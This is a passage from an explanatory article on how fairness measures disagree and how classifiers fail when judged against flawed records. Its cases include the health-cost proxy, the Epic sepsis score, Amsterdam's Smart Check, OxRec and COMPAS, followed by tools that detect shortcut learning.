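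Large relative gaps remain even in the best software. CaraComp cites a finding that the system ranked first in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio could mean 35.8% against 0.1%, or 0.0358% against 0.0001%. A rate of 35.8% would make the system unusable for these women, while 0.0358% might produce very few errors in a small database.

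### Why fairness measures disagree

The simplest measures of a gap are the difference between the highest and lowest group rates and the ratio of those rates. In the laboratory's results, these two measures move in opposite directions. The table compares White, Asian and Black people.

| Threshold | False positives: difference | False positives: ratio | True matches found: difference |
|---|---|---|---|
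| 0.70 | 39.4 points | 4.4 | 0.3 points |
| 0.75 | 21.3 points | 9.9 | 0.9 points |
| 0.80 | 5.5 points | about 140 | 0.7 points |
| 0.85 | 0.6 points | undefined | 2.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0 points | undefined | 11.0 points |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference shrinks to a seventh of its size, while the ratio grows about thirtyfold. Both are correct, because the difference measures how many extra false positives the worse-treated group gets per 100 searches, and the ratio measures how unevenly the remaining false positives fall on the two groups. The ratio also becomes unstable when the lower rate is close to zero, and at 0.85 it can't be calculated.

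The last column shows that a second gap appears as the first one closes. At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of true matches for Asian people, compared with 86.9% for Black people overall and 83.0% for Black men. A missed match may spare a guilty person and leave the victim without an answer, or leave a missing person unidentified.

Some measures combine both kinds of error. Tiago de Freitas Pereira and Sébastien Marcel proposed the fairness discrepancy rate for one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone, and the same arithmetic works here:

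fairness = 1 − [α × largest difference in false positive rates + (1 − α) × largest difference in false negative rates]

A score of 1 means no gap, and α is the weight on false positives. With equal weights, the 0.80 setting scores 0.969 and the 0.90 setting 0.945, so the setting that wrongly returns strangers for one in ten Black women looks fairer. With α at 0.9, the scores are 0.950 and 0.989, so the 0.90 setting looks fairer. The two settings tie when α is about 0.65. Someone has to choose α as well as the threshold, which means deciding how much worse a false lead is than a missed one. This disagreement between weightings is separate from the mathematical conflict between fairness criteria that arises when groups differ in how often the true answer is positive.

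The false positive rates above are grouped by the person in the submitted picture, but a false match harms the stranger whose custody picture comes up. The laboratory therefore also grouped false matches by the stranger, after reweighting its searches to match the sex and ethnicity of people arrested in England and Wales. Of the people wrongly returned as the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70, 29% were White men, the largest group, and 9% were Black women.

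The laboratory concludes from such results that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But White men made up 69% of the arrests among these groups and Black women 1%. Black women's share of the false candidates was therefore about nine times their share of arrests, while White men's was less than half of theirs. The false candidates came from a database with equal numbers from each group. The real database presumably holds far more White men, which would give the software more of them to return as false candidates.

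## Health, welfare and court systems judged against flawed records

The laboratory that tested the police software knew who was in every picture, so it could count errors directly. Hospitals, welfare offices and courts seldom know the truth about the people they score. Instead, they have records of spending, diagnoses, investigations and prosecutions, and they often use the same kind of record to train a system and to check it.

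### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to pick candidates. The key assumption is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The software must represent need as a number, and the developer of one widely used product chose the patient's future medical costs. Sick people usually cost more to treat, and insurers already record costs.

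Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied this product at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

The researchers first compared the scores with actual costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black and White patients with the same score therefore had about the same costs, and a developer who tested for racial bias this way would have found almost none.

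They then compared the scores with illness, which they measured by counting each patient's chronic conditions. At the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood test results than White patients with the same score.

Both results can hold because the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care is one likely reason. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

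Comparing each group's share of places in the programme would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so they seemed overrepresented. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer allocation by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no such swap remained, which raised the Black share above the cut-off to 46.5%.

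That figure describes an ideal allocation, which changing the label did not achieve. To measure the label's effect, the researchers trained two models on the same data, one to predict costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The product's developer confirmed the bias in data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a score that combined cost and health. The new score reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

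*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the original model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. The error was treating cost as a measure of need. Recorded diagnoses measure need better, but they are still a proxy label. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded conditions, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the one the researchers found.

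### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a tool that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, missing about 1,700 of roughly 2,550. Of the about 7,000 stays it flagged, only 12% involved sepsis, so more than 6,000 were false alarms.

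Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes alone and was imprecise. Hospitals write billing codes to get paid, and a code doesn't show when the illness began. The Michigan team looked for clinical signs of sepsis and used only scores from before its onset.

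The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of their suspicion and then appear to have predicted the diagnosis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Other tests found higher AUCs, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version.

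Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
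|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, although at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

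The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The new version is unreliable in the first hour of care unless the results of a standard blood count are available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before those results were available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

### How the definition changes the result

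Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States without showing the scores to staff. They judged the scores against three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, American hospitals report their quality of care using SEP-1, and public health officials track sepsis with the Adult Sepsis Event.

| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUC, all visits | AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department |
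|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

More than twice as many cases meet one definition of sepsis as meet another. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but had its highest AUC on SEP-1. The score has no single true accuracy, and two hospitals may report different AUCs only because they use different definitions.

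The AUC depends on the mix of patients, as it did for the pneumonia detector. Doctors sent the patient home from the emergency department in 68% of the visits, and most of these patients were easy to rank low. Among patients ill enough to be admitted, the score was much worse at separating sepsis from other illnesses.

We don't know whether the new version saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure its effect on deaths. Dutta and colleagues mention one hospital study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after an alert based on Epic's score came into use, but they consider the study highly vulnerable to bias. Greater awareness of sepsis may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care stayed the same.

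### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic only if doctors took a culture (a sample to test for infection) and gave antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis is therefore recorded as not having it. If the score also misses that patient, the researchers have to count the miss as a correct negative.

These records have selective labels, meaning the outcome is recorded only for people whom the system or its users chose to check or treat. A welfare office learns whether an application was wrong only if someone investigates it. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime only if it releases them.

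Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications from newcomers and 1,000 from long-term residents, and 5% of each group's applications contain a serious error. The office investigates 400 newcomers and 100 residents, chosen at random within each group, and finds 20 errors among the newcomers and 5 among the residents. If it treats every uninvestigated application as correct, newcomers appear to have an error rate of 2% and residents 0.5%. A model trained on these records will rate newcomers as four times as risky, although the only difference is how often the office checked them.

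The office could train only on the 500 investigated applications. It would then get the correct error rate, 5% for both groups, but only because it picked those applications at random. Real caseworkers investigate applications that look suspicious, so those applications differ from the ones the model will be used on. Either way, 75 of the 100 errors are missing from the records, and the office can't calculate a false negative rate.

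A system in use can also change the labels it is judged against. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff, but their Sepsis-3 labels still depended on which patients the doctors treated.

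### Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simpler set of rules that scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023 to check for improper grants. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination, which the audit found affected students with a non-European migration background.

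In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, so a false positive burdens the applicant. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

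The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It consulted outside experts and gave its code to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in 2025.

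Its training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the labels were selective. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The answer to whether the first model was biased depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

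| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications that it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The table also implies that the labels marked 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. If past caseworkers gave non-Dutch people that label too readily, some of the flags counted as correct were also mistakes.

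### The correction and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among cases labelled "investigation-worthy", it gave people with Western nationalities more weight and people with non-Western nationalities less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label without changing any individual record.

The city then used the corrected model on live applications in 2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, by the city's chosen measure.

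| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no gap | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model had also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Reweighting nearly closed that gap but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis hadn't included whether applicants had children.

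The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because more than half the cases in the model's training data were positive. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low one doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

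Chance may explain part of the change. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A 22% gap would put the rate for men at about 8.2%, so the model would have wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so a gap this large could easily occur even if the model treated men and women equally. The same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of bias if the rates of wrong flags were higher. Even so, the pilot couldn't give the city the evidence it needed that the model was fair.

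The journalists' figures also have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and returned totals. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

### The city's account

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register still says that the model is more effective than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. This fairly summarizes the tests before the pilot. The entry also says that the algorithm only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. These steps could prevent a wrongful refusal but could not prevent the burden of a needless investigation.

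Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic would not guarantee fairness to people who combine several, such as migrant women.

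Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city might never have measured that bias without Smart Check, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the bias. The pilot gave the city reason to reject this model, but no reason to think the old process was fair.

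### A wrong formula in Dutch probation

Dutch probation officers use OxRec, an algorithm that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, among other tools when they advise prosecutors and judges. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), a press release from the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), OxRec contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectors calculated that the risk had been misjudged in about a quarter of recommendations.

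The government gave the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, separate error rates of about 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. These rates fit the inspectors' estimate of "a quarter" if it counts recommendations with either error.

OxRec's output looked normal throughout, but this failure was much easier to find than the bias in the health-cost score. Calculating a few people's scores by hand with the correct formula would have exposed the mistake, even without a better measure of crime.

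The inspectors also warned that some of the tool's variables could lead to discrimination. In further answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government confirmed that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending, and said the probation service was examining whether parts of OxRec discriminate. Because of these correlations, including the variables can make the tool's predictions more accurate, but it also raises the scores of people from poor neighbourhoods regardless of what they have done.

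The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security plans to bring it back after the repairs because it considers the tool useful for efficient and consistent advice.

### COMPAS and two tests of fairness

The best-known dispute about risk scores in court concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. The table treats medium and high scores as "higher risk".

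| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not recorded as reoffending (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those recorded as reoffending (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Recorded as reoffending, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

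ProPublica correctly calculated that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk label from COMPAS, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, also correctly calculated that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants who got that label went on to reoffend, and replied that the label therefore meant about the same for both groups.

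*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Alexandra Chouldechova, 2017; included in Data Responsibly's 2024 course reader on fairness) shows why the two tests conflict. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of positive answers that are right. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

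FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, then by the formula their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
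| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In this example, nobody treated the groups differently, and the tool never used group membership. The group with the higher base rate gets more flags, and its wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people who don't reoffend.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap could come from base rates. If White defendants had kept their base rate of 39% but had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. That difference is most of the gap that ProPublica found.

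### What can be equal, and at what price

When base rates differ, the formula only rules out making PPV, FPR and FNR all equal across groups, unless the predictions are perfect. A model with better information can make fewer errors of every kind and reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict by writing that, in such cases, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

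Groups can have both equal PPV and equal false positive rates if their false negative rates differ. In the example, the first group's false positive rate would fall to 17% if the tool missed 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%. A court would then release more people from that group who go on to commit crimes, and some of their victims would probably belong to the same group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, gives a second result, which covers scores as well as yes-or-no labels. Suppose a score is calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, the groups' average scores must differ among people who reoffend, among people who don't, or both.

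Northpointe's defenders argue from these results that the tool is fair. A judge needs "higher risk" to mean the same for every defendant, they say, and unequal false positive rates then follow from the groups' different base rates, so they are not evidence of a biased tool. They add that equalising the rates would require different standards for different groups, which may itself be unlawful discrimination.

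People who side with ProPublica reply that a mathematical explanation for the harm does not excuse it. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended was still almost twice as likely to receive a damaging label as a white defendant who would not have reoffended. If no tool can equalise every measure of fairness, a court has to decide which error matters more, and it can make false positives less harmful by using the label to offer people support instead of to detain them.

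The choice between these views depends on what the label is for, as Amsterdam recognised when it picked a measure based on the burden of investigations. But both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on recorded offences, and the police may record offences more completely for one group than another. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffends, but the police record every case in the first group and only 80% in the second, so the recorded base rates are 50% and 40%. If 60% of the flagged people in each group have a recorded offence, the tool passes Northpointe's test. But if the police miss cases at random, 75% of the flagged people in the second group actually reoffended, compared with 60% in the first. The same label would then mean a lower risk for the group that the police watch more closely, just as the same health-cost score meant more illness for Black patients.

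## What further checks find and what they miss

Developers can go beyond the held-out test by checking the data before training, the finished model before release, and live cases afterwards. Each check needs something extra, such as a record of which camera took each picture or a second set of labels, so the failures a team can find depend largely on what it can obtain.

### Auditing the data before training

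A dataset audit looks for shortcuts before anyone trains the classifier. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin pictures from two clinics. One served patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A network trained on these pictures could learn to treat the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer.

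Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such features, and published it in the journal npj Digital Medicine in 2026. As Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, an earlier version of the paper, the tool calculates two scores for every recorded attribute. The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

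utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose two clinics supplied equal numbers of pictures and half of all the pictures show cancer, so H(label) is one bit. If 90% of one clinic's pictures and 10% of the other's show cancer, knowing the clinic removes about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty. If the shares are 63% and 37%, it removes only about 0.05 bits.

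The second score is detectability, which measures how well a separate network can work out the attribute from the picture alone. When a disease changes how the picture looks, the researchers train this network separately on pictures with the disease and pictures without it, so that it can't score well just by recognising the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

The table shows the scores for a public collection of 25,331 skin pictures, leaving out those with missing records.

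| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Picture height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Picture width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the picture's original dimensions probably matter because they identify the clinic or camera. The researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions, but the network could still recover much of this information.

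The researchers estimated how much damage a shortcut with a utility of only 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark that was easy to see and predicted the label about as well as the real attribute, trained a classifier, and then tested it on pictures where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to see and seldom reverse completely.

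The tool only audits attributes that somebody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues say it would have found the chest drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays automatically, but that seems too optimistic, because a radiologist had to look at the X-rays to find out which patients had drains. The tool also takes the labels as given, so it can't show that medical cost is a poor substitute for illness.

A doctor still has to judge which attributes are legitimate evidence, because a real symptom also has high utility and high detectability. The zero for skin colour means it did not predict cancer in this collection, but a classifier trained on few examples of dark skin could still make more mistakes on it. In a second dataset, on stigmatising language in medical notes, the clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of the three tasks. However, about 95% of patients at the children's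 clinic were Black, so a classifier that used the specialty could still treat racial groups differently.

A dataset audit flags features that a classifier might use, but it does not show which ones a trained classifier will use. There is some evidence that the flagged features deserve suspicion. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes a forerunner of the tool, compared the forerunner's scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and reports that it reliably found nearly invisible artefacts. Other groups are building similar tools, such as AEquity, described in Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*.

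### Splitting the results by known subgroup

The simplest further check on a trained model is to calculate its error rates for each subgroup. This requires a group label for every test case and enough cases in each group, and it is easy to underestimate how many are enough.

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested what happens with very few cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One of their datasets contained microscope pictures of tissue, with or without breast cancer that had spread, from two hospitals whose equipment produced different colours. They chose 1,000 pictures so that 98% of the cancer pictures came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other. They used 800 for training and 200 for validation (comparing versions of a model during development). Each rare combination of hospital and diagnosis then had eight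 training pictures and two validation pictures.

The network scored 99.0% in validation, with two errors. Both were in the same rare group, so a table of results by subgroup would have shown 0% for that group and 100% for the other three. On a test set with 1,700 pictures in each group, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group. The table would have correctly revealed a problem in one rare group, but the other rare group's perfect score was based on just two pictures.

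Such a small validation set is also a poor basis for choosing between models. With only two pictures in a rare group, each picture changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. If one model is right on 90% of a rare group and another on 50%, the worse model will match or beat the better one on two independent pictures about 35% of the time.

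Delzer and Bender used the average over the four groups to select versions of several correction methods, which are meant to stop a trained network from using a shortcut. Some of these methods need group labels, and a few did better with error-prone labels than with correct ones. On artificial pictures of squares, one method reached 64.2% with error-prone labels and 61.3% with correct ones. The researchers think the two-picture groups most likely made the selection unreliable, but they did not check this by repeating the experiment with a larger validation set.

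Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent correction method, had the best average accuracy on six of nine datasets. It edits each picture until the network's answer changes, and a judge then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and the edited picture is added to the training data with its original label. This raised accuracy on the tissue pictures from 55.3% to 78.7%, but made no difference on a second version of that dataset, where only one combination was rare.

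In these experiments, another network judged the edited pictures, and it had been trained on balanced data that a real team would not have. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures, four edits for each of 1,000 originals.

### Searching for unknown subgroups

A team that doesn't know which subgroups matter can search for them. One method, spectral relevance analysis, produces a heatmap for each picture showing which parts contributed to the network's answer. It then groups similar heatmaps, so that pictures the network classified using the background, for example, should be in a different group from those it classified using the object.

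Delzer and Bender got nearly perfect groups when the shortcut was a bright or dark background. But they could not get usable groups for four of their nine datasets, even though they knew what they were looking for. In some tissue pictures, a black bar covered part of the image, and the method grouped the pictures by this bar instead of by the hospital's colours. In photographs of faces, where the planted shortcut was the person's sex, the method often grouped by background colour. The black bar and the background colour may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance, so the method was not necessarily wrong, though it missed the planted ones.

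The automatic grouping also almost never worked by itself. The researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand on plots of the heatmaps, and they doubted that someone who didn't know about the shortcut could have done the same.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a much simpler search. It is based on the idea that a fully trained network uses the shortcut for most pictures and memorises the exceptions. If memorised answers depend on fine details, blurring the picture should change them more often than it changes answers based on the shortcut.

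Kumar tested blurring on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Blurring changed the network's answer for about 70% of the pictures with a mismatched background, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split the pictures of each kind of bird by whether the network's answer had changed, and retrained the network with equal weight on all four sets. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels determined the weights.

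Only 169 of the 462 pictures the search flagged had a mismatched background. The mistakes did little harm, because they only gave extra weight to some ordinary pictures. Accuracy on the two common combinations fell by less than two percentage points.

This is a promising result from one dataset and one training run. Blurring is also well suited to Waterbirds, because a forest still looks like a forest when blurred. If the shortcut were a small metal token on an X-ray, blurring could remove the token and change the network's answers for the pictures that follow the shortcut, when the method needs those answers to stay the same. The method uses no group labels, but Kumar needed them to measure the improvement. A team without them could not tell whether the retrained model did better on its worst group.

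*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for shortcuts in the network's internal features instead. It takes examples from different categories that get the same answer, finds the features these examples share, and retrains the last layer so that those features no longer predict the answer. This can capture cues that are hard to put into words, such as particular pixels. The method requires access to the network's internals and labelled examples that the network has not memorised.

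### Altering the inputs automatically

Changing one detail of an input, as the matched-input audits of hate-speech classifiers did, gives more direct evidence of what a classifier uses. In those audits, a person chose which words to swap, but two recent systems use language models to choose.

For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a language model unlabelled training examples. The model writes short programs that each test for a surface pattern, such as a negative word in the second of two sentences. The system keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and the system measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

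The researchers tested this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the edits showed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of the associated label were about ten times higher in training examples with that pattern. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses it, and the same caution applies to anything a dataset audit flags.

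The system also passed a test for false alarms. On film reviews, where words of praise or blame are legitimate evidence, it found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns it could test on BERT.

On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method found ten patterns, which included words for all of the eight groups that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by nine of these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that an earlier study reached with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

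Ravuru and Srivastava tested a different correction method, which uses patterns. For all eight groups, their patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones than a simple list of insulting words did. A team that measures only worst-group accuracy can't tell whether it has reduced one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

The system can only find patterns that fit into a short program, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. When the researchers checked 100 accepted edits by hand, they found that six had changed the right answer. Some edits also removed several patterns at once, which exaggerates the effect of each one.

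*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a language model agent that can generate and edit pictures and obtain a classifier's scores for them. SAIA proposes a cue that the classifier may rely on, tests it, and writes down a conclusion. It then generates new pictures that should get high or low scores if the conclusion is right, and starts again if they don't.

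To measure how well this works, the researchers built 130 object detectors with planted cues, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' behaviour better than those of simpler methods. SAIA was less successful with cues that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons on men, probably because the agent defaults to the usual association. It also found apparent cues in widely used models, including one for self-driving cars that detects pedestrians partly by the presence of a crosswalk. That model might be worse at detecting pedestrians who cross elsewhere.

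Finding one cue does not rule out others. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built ten more detectors with two planted cues each. When a detector needed both cues, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Real classifiers may well have several shortcuts that can each produce the answer. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by late 2026, so a newer model might do better. But the method also depends on how realistic the generated pictures are, a particular problem for rare subjects.

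### Testing the classifier in a new place

External validation requires only labelled cases from a new place or time, so researchers can do it without first guessing which shortcut a classifier has learned. It showed that the pneumonia detector and the first Epic sepsis score were less accurate than their original results suggested.

To make the test informative, the team should finalize the model and the threshold before looking at the new cases, because adjusting either one afterwards turns those cases into training data. The team should include every eligible case from a given period, since a hand-picked set may leave out blurred or ambiguous ones. They also need a way to determine the right answer for each case that does not depend on the classifier's output.

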